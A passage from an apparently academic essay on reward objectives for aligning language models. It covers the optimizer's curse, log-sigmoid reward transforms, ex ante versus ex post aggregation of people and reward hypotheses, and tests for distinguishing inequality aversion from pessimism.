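The arithmetic is the same if the five draws are five surveyed users and the 10% are users whom the response harms. The survey has a 59% chance of including none of the harmed users, so the equally distributed equivalent in a small survey tends to be too high and the measured inequality too low. Noise in each person's estimate has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel.

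### Choosing the highest estimate

The second-order result describes the average effect of noise on a response. It is no longer reliable when an optimizer picks the highest-scoring response, because the errors of the chosen response don't average zero. Decision analysts call the resulting overestimate the optimizer's curse, and it is why best-of-n sampling overestimates the reward of the response it selects.

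*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the size of the effect for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The separation is the gap in true value between one option and the next best.

| Separation | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
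| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

A simulation error made the figures in the original 2006 paper too low for every separation between 0.2 and 3. For a separation of 1, the paper gave the overestimate as 0.22. According to the corrected figures, someone can choose correctly most of the time and still expect too much from the choice.

A concave objective doesn't prevent selection from favoring noisy estimates. Suppose a system samples ten responses like X and ten like Y, with independent errors, and keeps the one with the highest score under f(w) = −e^(−w). A typical Y scores lower than a typical X because of the noise. But the noise also helps Y win the selection, since the best-scoring Y has an estimated equivalent of about 2.1 on average, compared with about 1.6 for the best-scoring X. In this example the system ends up with the better response, but if X had the large error instead,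 selection would favor the unequal response because of its noise.

Concavity reduces the overestimate. If the objective were the plain average of the two people's rewards, the best of the ten Y responses would appear to be worth about 2.4, against a true value of 1.5. The concave function lowers this to 2.1 because a large overestimate for one person adds little to the total when the other person's estimate stays near 1.5. With only one person and one score per response, the concave function would not affect the choice, because it is increasing and so keeps the scores in the same order.

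An explicit deduction for uncertainty has to be large to offset the overrating that comes from picking the highest-scoring response. With β = 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the exponential formula deducts 0.5, but the higher-scoring of two equally good responses is overrated by 0.56 on average. Yu and colleagues use the classical result that the largest of N such errors averages at most √(2 log N). This limit is 3.7 for a thousand responses and 5.3 for a million, so the overestimate keeps growing, but slowly.

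The problem gets worse when a system selects repeatedly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a language model system that tries several changes to itself and keeps the one with the best measured result. If the developers measure the changes on fresh data, the winner's gain is overstated by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that is real, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ is the average of the largest of that many standard normal draws. With ten candidates, κ is about 1.54, so if half the variation is real, the overstatement is about 0.77σ. Accepting only changes that appear to help can add to the bias. A change that really lowers performance by 1 point, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also 1, passes the test about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured effect is too high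 by about 1.53 points on average.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modeling blog, stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but errs in taking the winning estimate at face value. This is right when all the estimates are equally noisy, but unequal noise can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. One response has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The first has the higher estimate, but its posterior mean is 1, while the second's is 1.2.

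Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. If developers choose the response with the highest posterior mean, and their assumptions about the population are right, they won't be disappointed on average. Posterior means already account for the luck that probably inflates a very high estimate, and they do so for whichever response the developers choose.

For an inequality-averse objective, though, posterior means hide some of the inequality, as in the population example. Averaging f over the joint posterior of everyone's rewards solves both problems, because it gives the expected value of the objective given all the data, and choosing the response with the highest expected value doesn't create an upward bias. But if the developers' assumptions are wrong, an optimizer will tend to find the responses for which those assumptions are most wrong.

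### Concave transforms with other purposes

Some reward transforms are concave for reasons that have little to do with inequality aversion or pessimism. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) begin by asking which transform of a Bradley-Terry reward is best, given that any increasing function preserves the ranking of responses.

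They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to produce the starting model's responses given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by the probability that it is good. Raising that second probability to the power 1/γ makes the adjustment stronger or weaker. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty of strength γ multiplies the starting probability by e^(u/γ) instead, where u is the reward used in training. The two policies match if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which in the Bradley-Terry model is

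u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. This is the log-sigmoid transform. It is close to a straight line when r is far below the reference and almost flat when r is far above it.

The flat part of the transform keeps small improvements to good responses from having a large effect. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the second response rather than the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference, and that a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

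One reason given for the transform concerns errors in the reward model. But the transform contains no estimate of uncertainty, so it reduces the benefit of a very high reward in the same way however uncertain the reward estimate is.

In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on the transformed reward did better at every distance from the starting model. They also relied less on shortcuts that reward models tend to overrate, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. They received fewer very high and very low rewards. This narrower spread is across prompts and responses, so it concerns inequality between people only to the extent that different people ask different things. Seen on its own, it could be mistaken for inequality aversion.

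The choice of reference reward matters as much as the shape of the transform. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt to estimate the 85th percentile of reward, which they used as the reference. Subtracting this reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt made performance worse. A reference of 0 does not work because the Bradley-Terry model has no fixed zero point, so a reward of 0 can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

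The log-sigmoid also responds to noise differently from the usual prioritarian functions. The table shows the effect of a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward relative to the reference | Transformed reward without noise | Average loss due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.01 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.11 |
| +4 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The loss from noise is largest near the reference, where the curve bends most, and about a tenth as large for someone far below it. If developers applied this transform to each person's reward, noise would barely lower the score of a response that leaves someone very badly off. The transform would also give people at −4 and −6 nearly equal weight, and both much more weight than someone at +2. This is closer to wanting everyone to have enough than to giving people steadily more priority the worse off they are.

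When a response should have several properties, Wang and colleagues add up the transformed rewards. If people's judgments of the properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed rewards have a higher sum for the balanced response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

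Adding the concavely transformed scores for the two properties would give a prioritarian sum if the properties were two people. But a low harmlessness score is a flaw in a response, and it doesn't necessarily leave one person worse off than another. Wang and colleagues contrast their aim with Bakker and colleagues' use of welfare functions.

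## Does it matter whether uncertainty or people are aggregated first?

To train on a value table, developers have to reduce it to a single score. If they take plain averages over both people and hypotheses, the order makes no difference. But if they use a concave function or a minimum over either one, the order can change which response scores highest.

Ex ante evaluation averages over the hypotheses to find each person's expected reward, then compares people, while ex post evaluation compares people under each hypothesis and then averages the results. *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) describes a country with two sectors of equal size, where everyone earns $1,000 a month without foreign trade. With trade, one sector still earns $1,000, while the other earns $1,500 if foreign demand is strong and $600 if it is weak.

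Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely, and the government uses the harmonic mean across people. If it averages over demand first (ex ante), the two sectors expect $1,000 and $1,050, which is as good as $1,024 for everyone, so the government should allow trade. If it aggregates across people first (ex post), strong demand is as good as $1,200 for everyone and weak demand is as good as $750. These average $975, so the government should forbid trade.

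### Three options and five rules

In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997), Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler argue that anyone who cares about both ex ante and ex post inequality has to consider inequality and uncertainty together. They compare three options for two people, here called Ann and Bob, in two equally likely states of the world, which can stand for two reward hypotheses. Each cell gives Ann's reward, then Bob's.

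| | Option 1 (shared fate) | Option 2 (opposite fates) | Option 3 (fixed winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Here are the scores under five rules. Where a rule uses the square root, squaring the average converts it back into an equivalent reward.

| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante priority (square root of each person's expected reward) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
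| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average across people, under the worst hypothesis | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each person's worst case, then averaged | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Square root on every cell | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In option 2, Ann and Bob each expect 0.5, so their expectations are equal and ex ante priority gives 0.5. But under either hypothesis, one of them has 1 and the other has 0. The average of the square roots is 0.5, and squaring it gives an equally distributed equivalent of 0.25.

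The pessimistic rules also give different values for option 2. The average across people is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so its worst case is 0.5. But each person's own worst case is 0, so the average of those worst cases is 0. The utilitarian objective of Zhong and colleagues uses each party's own worst case, because each party has its own confidence set.

A rule's ranking of options 1 and 3 shows whether it is inequality-averse or pessimistic. Option 1 involves uncertainty without inequality, and option 3 involves inequality without uncertainty. The two inequality-averse rules rank option 1 higher, while the two pessimistic rules rank option 3 higher. A rule's score for option 2 shows whether it aggregates over uncertainty or people first, since each of these four rules scores option 2 the same as either option 1 or option 3.

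Taking the square root of every cell before averaging doesn't distinguish inequality from uncertainty. All three options contain two 0s and two 1s, so they get the same score regardless of which row or column each number is in. A developer who averages the square roots of all the scores in a batch, across users and ensemble members together, is using this rule.

*Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) cites a related result that only utilitarianism makes ex ante and ex post evaluation always agree. Taking the square root of the reward in every cell gives the same answer whether we aggregate uncertainty or people first, but it is also utilitarian in form, because it is a plain sum of the square roots.

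### Values between the two orders

Many people would rank option 1 above option 2, because option 1 leaves nobody worse off than anyone else, and option 2 above option 3, because option 2 gives Bob a chance of winning. Neither order of aggregation gives this ranking, since each produces a tie. Gilboa and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two orders' results, with the Gini index measuring inequality. When one person gets 0 and the other gets 1, the Gini-based equivalent is also 0.25, so with equal weights the three options score 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25.

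Gajdos and Maurin asked which rules would satisfy a few weak axioms. Their planner has one way of valuing a row, where only people differ, and another way of valuing a column, where only the hypotheses differ. In terms of the value table, the axioms are:

- **Ordering.** The planner can rank any two tables, and the ranking is continuous.
- **Monotonicity.** Raising every cell makes a table better.
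- **Dominance.** If every row and every column of one table is at least as good as in another, the table is at least as good. If any row or column is also strictly better, so is the table.
- **Conditional dominance.** Suppose each cell is a personal factor multiplied by a factor for the hypothesis. If two tables have the same personal factors, the one with the better list of hypothesis factors is better.
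- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying every cell of both tables by the same positive number preserves their ranking.

They prove that under these axioms, a table's value lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post values when the two differ, and equals them when they agree.

Option 2 shows how the proof works. Suppose the planner averages over hypotheses and uses the square root across people, so each column of option 2 is worth 0.5 and each row 0.25. By dominance, option 2 is worse than a table with 0.5 in every cell, which has equally good columns and better rows, and better than a table with 0.25 in every cell, which has equally good rows and worse columns. Its value is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5. For other tables, the proof builds similar comparison tables by multiplying the value of each row by the value of each column and rescaling. Conditional dominance and homogeneity then determine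 what those tables are worth.

A planner who treats the two people alike and the two hypotheses alike can rank the options in only three ways. If the planner is more averse to inequality than to uncertainty, the ranking is 1, 2, 3. If the planner is more averse to uncertainty, it is 3, 2, 1. A planner equally averse to both considers all three options equally good.

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each order gets, and the weight can vary from table to table. Gajdos and Maurin add axioms that narrow the choice, including one set that leads to the simple mean of the ex ante and ex post values. They also say homogeneity isn't essential. Requiring instead that the ranking stay the same when a constant is added to every cell leads to the same general class of rules. That requirement suits Bradley-Terry rewards better, since comparisons don't fix the rewards' zero point.

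Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, also allow for both a preference for shared fates and a preference for lotteries over unfair allocations. They start from a Gini-type average of people's expected amounts and add a quadratic term for correlations between people.

### Fleurbaey's case for comparing people first

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) objects that mixing the two orders combines their drawbacks. Under the simple mean, option 2 is worth 0.375, so the planner prefers it to a certain 0.3 for each person. But whichever hypothesis is true, option 2 gives one person 1 and the other 0, which the planner values at only 0.25. The planner therefore chooses option 2 knowing that its outcome will be worse than 0.3 for each person. The planner also prefers a certain 0.45 for each person to option 2, although Ann and Bob both expect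 0.5 from option 2.

Purely ex ante evaluation avoids the conflict with people's expectations, but it can still lead to choosing options that are sure to turn out worse. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. In both cases, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without the change. But if everyone has a good enough chance of gaining, nobody's expected well-being falls, so the change counts as harmless ex ante. According to *Efficiency, Equity, and Social Rationality under Uncertainty* (Miyagishima 2017), Grant showed in 1995 that every ex ante egalitarian rule conflicts with statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a better outcome in every state is better.

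Fleurbaey makes statewise dominance an axiom and adds two others. First, if neither of two options produces inequality under any hypothesis, the one with the higher expected reward is better. Second, if there is no uncertainty, an option that gives everyone a higher reward is better. A continuous ranking that satisfies all three axioms must rank options by their expected equally distributed equivalent.

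1. Replace each row with its equally distributed equivalent, given to everyone. The new row is exactly as good as the old one under that hypothesis, so by dominance the new table is as good as the old one.
2. Everyone now has the same reward under each hypothesis, so we can rank the new tables by expected reward.

For option 2, the first step gives 0.25 to both people under both hypotheses, so option 2 is exactly as good as a certain 0.25 for each. Under Gajdos and Maurin's axioms, option 2 is strictly better than a certain 0.25 for each, because each person's expected reward is higher. The disagreement is over whether a higher expected reward counts in an option's favor when we already know that its outcome will be no better.

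Fleurbaey also objects to the common ex post rule of summing a concave function over people and then averaging over states. For the three options, this means taking the square root of every cell. The rule values option 1 at 0.25 and so ranks it below a certain 0.3 for everyone, although both people expect 0.5 from option 1 and no inequality can arise. The rule goes wrong by averaging the square roots over the hypotheses without first converting each row back into an equivalent reward.

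This conversion also solves a problem with noisy reward estimates. In the earlier population example, where f(w) = −e^(−w) and the true rewards and the noise each have a variance of 1, the correct penalty for inequality is 0.5. If everyone shares one uncertain reward, the correct penalty is 0.

| Method | Penalty when people's rewards differ | Penalty when everyone shares one uncertain reward |
|---|---|---|
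| Ex ante, using posterior means | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of f over everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the expected equally distributed equivalent gives the correct penalty in both cases.

A risk that everyone shares arguably deserves a penalty, because bad luck would mean a catastrophe for the whole population. Fleurbaey answers that this intuition comes from worrying about later generations, who should already be in the table. The equivalent for an AI system would be rewards that include the side effects of a widespread failure.

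A drawback of his criterion is that whether someone should take a risk can depend on how well off unaffected people are. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2013) illustrates this with Robinson, who wants to climb a tree, and Friday, who is on the other side of the island. Suppose Robinson's well-being is 5 if he stays on the ground and either 9 or 2, with equal probability, if he climbs. The most egalitarian version of the criterion uses the expected well-being of whoever is worst off. If Friday's well-being is 10, climbing raises this from 5 to 5.5, so Robinson should climb. If Friday's well-being is 5, climbing lowers it from 5 to 3.5, so he shouldn't. An assistant that used this rule might need to know how well off unaffected people are before it could answer one user's question.

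Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that if people who face no risk and aren't affected must not influence the ranking, the criterion has to be either utilitarian or a kind of product. When all rewards are positive, the simplest such product is expected Nash welfare. Friday doesn't affect its ranking, because his well-being multiplies every outcome by the same factor. But under this criterion Robinson shouldn't climb, even though climbing would raise his expected well-being from 5 to 5.5. The average of √9 and √2 is about 2.21, which is less than √5, about 2.24.

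### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that comparing only final outcomes leaves out fairness. In Fleurbaey's version of the example, someone can give Ann a prize worth 4 or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so ex post rules rank the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

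Fleurbaey replies that if losing after a fair toss is better than losing without one, the number 0 doesn't fully describe Bob's situation, so we should correct the number and keep the rule. Suppose a fair chance is worth 0.5 to the loser. With the square root, the outcome after a coin toss is then worth 1.83 instead of 1, so the ex post rule recommends the toss. Fleurbaey and Zuber make the same argument about a parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which of two children gets a sweet than simply give it to one of them.

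Ex ante rules favor the toss without any correction, but they may keep favoring another toss after each result. Once Ann has won, she expects 4 and Bob expects 0, so a second toss would again make their expectations equal. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal solve this by letting the decision depend on the past, so that one toss is enough.

### Would full information change the choice?

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing the option with the highest expected value for every person. In their example, two children will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The other gives one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get perfect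 sight, so the second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she would rightly choose 0.8 for both. That choice requires a fairly strong aversion to inequality. The harmonic mean of 1 and 0.65 is 0.79, which favors 0.8 for both, but averaging their square roots gives an equivalent of 0.82, which favors the unequal outcome.

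Teresa doesn't know which child would be unlucky, but she knows that if she found out, she would choose the equal medicine either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Both children's guardians might prefer the gamble, but only because neither knows the result. With full information, the unlucky child's guardian would want the equal medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't think this argument settles cases where more information could support either choice. For example, if Adam were the only patient, knowing the result would sometimes favor the gamble and sometimes the safe medicine.

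Teresa may still care about fair chances. If having had a chance of perfect sight makes a bad result less unfair, she can include that chance in the description of the outcome. She must then decide whether the unequal outcome, with its fair chance, is better than 0.8 for both. Either way, she can be sure she would decide the same with full information.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses Johann Frick's reply in defense of ex ante evaluation. If a vaccine's benefit to one person outweighs a tiny risk of death, it is right to give it to that person. It also seems right to give it to a second person in the same position, then a third, and so on. In a large enough population, someone will almost certainly die, so the ex post view may forbid the program even though it was reasonable for each person separately.

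Steuwer thinks the argument from full information answers Frick in some cases. If a genetic predisposition determines who will die, the victim's fate is already settled, and the vaccine was never in that person's interest. But if death depends on a random mutation, even complete knowledge of everyone today wouldn't identify the victim, so everyone could accept the risk without being misinformed. Steuwer therefore supports ex ante evaluation for objective chance, but treats a victim whose fate is settled but unknown as certain to be harmed.

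In another of Steuwer's cases, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each resident an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance that anyone dies is about 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, and about 63% in the whole state. Suppose well-being is 1 for an unharmed person, 0.95 for someone who loses a finger, and 0 for someone who dies. With the chemical, the expected lowest well-being is 0.99 in the county and 0.37 in the state, compared with 0.95 in both without it. Under a rule that maximizes expected lowest well-being, the county should use the chemical and the state shouldn't, though each resident faces the same risk either way. An AI company that used the rule might likewise approve a feature for any small group of its users but reject it for all of them.

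Uncertainty about rewards is mostly of the kind for which Steuwer accepts the argument from full information. The unfamiliar scholarship already suits a particular student or it doesn't, and chance plays no part in which is true. If two reward models disagree about whether it suits her, that doesn't give her a chance of a better result. This is a good reason to compare people under each reward hypothesis before averaging. It also weakens Diamond's argument here, although some philosophers think a lottery can be fair even if its result is already settled and merely unknown.

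Ex ante evaluation can also depend on how we describe people. Steuwer considers a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. She doesn't know who has which disease. If she thinks of the patients by name, they have identical prospects. If she thinks of them as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y", a treatment may help one at the other's expense. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual statement of the principle is incomplete, and that one way of completing it makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism.

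The admissions assistant could face the same problem. Suppose it has two users, one with a high income and one with a low income, and an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant is worth 9 to the first and 1 to the second. If the developers label the columns "first user" and "second user" and think either is equally likely to be the one with the low income, each user's expected value is 5, and ex ante priority gives 5. If they label the columns by income, ex ante priority with the square root gives an equivalent of 4. The expected equally distributed equivalent is 4 with either set of labels.

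### An objective with two parameters

Fleurbaey's criterion includes inequality aversion but no pessimism. He assumes that the expected value correctly measures each person's interests under uncertainty, and developers who distrust their reward models may reject this. They can use one concave function, g, across people and another, φ, across hypotheses. Let r_hi be person i's reward under hypothesis h, and let p_h be the probability of that hypothesis. With n people and k hypotheses, the objective is

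e_h = g⁻¹[(g(r_h1) + … + g(r_hn)) / n]

W = φ⁻¹[p₁φ(e₁) + … + p_kφ(e_k)].

The first line gives the equally distributed equivalent under each hypothesis, and the second gives the certainty equivalent of those values. The ex ante version applies φ to each person's column first and then g across people.

Suppose g(x) = x^a and φ(x) = x^b, with a and b above 0 and at most 1. An exponent of 1 means no aversion, and smaller exponents mean more aversion. The options then have these values.

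| a (people) | b (hypotheses) | Option 1 | Option 2, people first | Option 2, hypotheses first | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The value of option 1 depends only on b and that of option 3 only on a, so a developer can set each parameter by deciding what the corresponding option is worth, or estimate both from people's choices. As with the exponential formula, the objective applies a single concave function to every cell when the parameters are equal.

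Setting b to 1 gives Fleurbaey's criterion. Lowering b keeps statewise dominance but gives up the axiom that people who share the same risk should get the option with the highest expected reward. Pessimism is meant to give up that axiom when the expected reward comes from an unreliable reward model, but when everyone faces a known gamble, giving it up overrides what they would all want.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) develop a general method with the same two steps in *Fair management of social risk*. They replace the allocation in each state with an equal allocation that is just as good, then find a certainty equivalent. The second step accounts for individuals' own attitudes to risk, separately from inequality aversion. At the egalitarian extreme, Miyagishima takes the lowest payoff in each state and values the resulting gamble at the most cautious person's certainty equivalent.

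Hayashi and Lombardi use sets of weights instead of concave functions, so the evaluator considers the least favorable weights on people and the least favorable beliefs about states. Each person can have a different set of beliefs in their ex ante version, while society has one set for everyone in the ex post version. A developer who compares people first can't combine Ann's worst hypothesis with Bob's if the two hypotheses can't both be true.

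The effects of a and b are not independent, even when the two parameters are kept separate. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a response is worth 9 to both people under the first but 9 to one and 1 to the other under the second. With b at 0.5, the penalty for uncertainty depends on how the objective combines the two people's values.

| Rule across people | Values under the two hypotheses | Average | Certainty equivalent | Penalty for uncertainty |
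|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 and 5 | 7 | 6.85 | 0.15 |
| Square root | 9 and 4 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 9 and 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

More inequality aversion increases the penalty here because only one hypothesis involves inequality. If the first hypothesis gave both people 1, the minimum would be 1 under both hypotheses and the penalty would disappear. Fleurbaey and Zuber warn that distributive preferences can affect how society handles ambiguity in ways that may be problematic. They tentatively suggest combining people's beliefs earlier, separately from their preferences.

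### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent whose return has one number for each objective. A utility function combines these numbers, and developers have to choose between the utility of the expected returns and the expected utility of the returns. If each objective is one person's reward, these are ex ante and ex post evaluation, respectively.

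Suppose an assistant has time to help only one of two students each day and picks one at random. The student it helps gets 1 and the other gets 0. With the square root across students, the utility of expected returns gives an equivalent of 0.5, while the expected utility of a single day's returns gives 0.25. But if each return is a student's average over 100 days, the expected utility gives 0.499, because random choice over that many days gives both students close to 0.5.

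Uncertainty about rewards doesn't even out over time in the same way. Suppose the assistant gives both students the same kind of help every day, and the developers don't know whether it suits Ann or Bob. After 100 days, one student has had 1 and the other 0 every day. The expected utility is still 0.25, because the same hypothesis was true throughout.

An objective can therefore average over the policy's random choices for each person first, then compare people under each hypothesis, and combine the hypotheses last. MaxMin-RLHF starts this way, averaging each group's reward over prompts and responses before finding the lowest group average. With an ensemble of reward models for each group, developers could find the lowest group average under each ensemble member and then combine the results.

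This works only if the ensemble members represent plausible hypotheses about what people value. If they differ only because of random seeds, comparing groups under each member can make equally well-off groups look unequal. The lower of two such groups' noisy scores is too low on average, by 0.56 in the earlier example, and adding members doesn't reduce this error. Averaging each group's scores over a large ensemble before comparing the groups removes it.

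## How can one test which of the two a trained system applies?

Some training data can't support a test. In the earlier example from Zhong and colleagues, two equal camps value options A, B and C at 1, ½, 0 and 0, ½, 1, so every pooled comparison is a tie. The comparisons would also be ties if everyone were indifferent among the options, or if the camps valued them at 1, 0, ½ and 0, 1, ½, which would make C the compromise instead of B. A system trained on these comparisons could pick B only by luck, so picking B wouldn't show that it gives priority to the worst off.

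### What annotator records add

The problem extends beyond this example. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average reward without information about annotators, even from unlimited comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version of this for people who choose without error. Shirali and colleagues add that standard estimators, which minimize an average loss over the data, also can't recover how much reward differences vary between people.

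The second obstacle disappears if developers know which pairs of labels came from the same person. Suppose people compare A with C twice. If there are two opposed camps, a person's two answers agree about 61% of the time, because each person leans one way. If everyone is indifferent, they agree 50% of the time. Shirali and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the variance between people,

V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(d)².

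Here J₁ is the probability that the same person picks A both times, J₂ is the probability that they pick A and then C, and σ′(d) is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average reward difference d. With opposed camps, J₁ is 0.303 and J₁ + J₂ is 0.5, so V is 0.053 / 0.0625, or 0.85, which approximates the true variance of 1. With indifference, V is 0. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of different questions can estimate J₁ and J₂.

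Another option is to ask people about three responses at once. The subtitle of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". In the example with two camps, people choosing one favorite from A, B and C would pick B about 31% of the time under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model. If people were indifferent, they would pick B 33% of the time. If C were the compromise, they would pick C about 31% of the time. These differences are small, but enough anonymous answers would reveal them.

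Even a complete record of people's comparisons between responses doesn't show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that ranks responses the same way under all rewards that fit the comparisons must be a weighted sum of people's rewards. This excludes maximin and Nash welfare. A test for priority therefore needs an outside scale for comparing people, such as ratings or measured outcomes.

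### Five tests

The tests are easiest to run if the tester can feed invented value tables into the scoring rule. A tester who has only the finished policy must describe the situations in prompts, and the answers may reflect text about fairness in the model's training data rather than its training objective. Retraining on edited data avoids this problem but costs more.

The table gives predictions for a system with only one of the two attitudes. These predictions come from the exponential formula with β = 5 and equally likely hypotheses.

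| Test | Priority only | Pessimism only |
|---|---|---|
| One person: an answer worth 9 or 1, or a sure 4 | Uncertain answer is worth 5, so choose it | Uncertain answer is worth 3.55, so choose the 4 |
| Two people with known rewards: 9 and 1, or 4 each | Unequal answer is worth 3.55, so choose 4 each | Unequal answer is worth 5, so choose it |
| More labels, same preferences | Deduction levels off above zero | Deduction falls towards zero |
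| Swap two people's rewards under one hypothesis | Value rises from 3.55 to 5, or stays the same | Value falls from 5 to 3.55, or stays the same |
| Offer information about a rejected answer | Worth nothing | Worth up to 1.90 |

One test is to give the system a case with one person and uncertain rewards. With only one person there is no inequality, so any deduction must come from the uncertainty. The developers could have caused this deduction without intending to, by choosing a concave function to promote equality and applying it to each person's reward under each reward model.

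**Many people, known rewards.** Here any deduction must come from inequality. The tester has to know the size of each group and each person's rewards, which takes many labels per person. Otherwise a system that is pessimistic about how many users are badly served would also reject the unequal answer. If a system makes a deduction in both of the first two tests, it has both attitudes or doesn't distinguish between them. Equal deductions suggest that it applies a single concave function to everything.

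**More labels.** The new labels should come from the same people and concern the same responses. A falling deduction isn't enough to show pessimism, because noise also inflates measured inequality. In the earlier population example, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, which takes four times as many labels, lowered the inequality penalty on raw estimates from 1.0 to 0.625. A rule that deducts only for noise would go from 0.5 to 0.125. If the deduction is D₁ at first and D₄ with four times the labels, and the part due to noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the part that would remain with unlimited data is

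(4D₄ − D₁) / 3.

This gives 0.5 for the inequality penalty and 0 for the noise penalty. The same test would detect an egalitarian rule applied to lower bounds, which can change which group it prioritizes when one group supplies more labels. But pessimism can look like priority if the new labels are uninformative. Young's coin-flip construction shows that some uncertainty remains no matter how many labels of the wrong kind are added.

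One test is to swap two people's rewards under only one hypothesis. Suppose an answer is worth 9 to the first person and 1 to the second under both hypotheses. If the rewards are swapped under the second hypothesis, each person gets 9 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, as in the earlier comparison of three options. The swap raises the answer's value under an inequality-averse rule that averages over hypotheses first, and lowers it under a rule that is pessimistic about each person separately.

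Rules that combine people first don't respond to this swap. For those rules, the tester can start with an answer worth 9 to both people under one hypothesis and 1 to both under the other, then swap the second person's two rewards. This second swap lowers the value under priority from 5 to 3.55 and raises the value under pessimism about the average across people from 3.55 to 5.

One test is whether the system will give up some reward to get information before it chooses. Suppose a pessimistic system rejects the unfamiliar scholarship, worth 9 or 1, in favor of the dull answer, worth 4. If it could first learn which hypothesis is true, it would get 9 or 4, which it values at 5.90. The information is worth the difference between 5.90 and 4, or 1.90. A system that rejects an answer because its known rewards to different people are 9 and 1 would gain nothing from further labels.

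The test must use an answer that the system rejects. A system with no pessimism would accept the scholarship answer at its average of 5, but it should also give up as much as 1.5 in reward to learn the truth, because knowing it would raise the average to 6.5. The test also fails for WCO. The worst case after learning the truth is still the dull answer's 4, so the information has no value under a strict worst-case rule. A policy that can't ask questions or request labels also can't show whether it would give up reward for information.

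### Splitting the variance

A tester with a full value table can measure both kinds of spread directly. The variance over all cells equals

(variance between people's average rewards) + (average variance of each person's reward across hypotheses).

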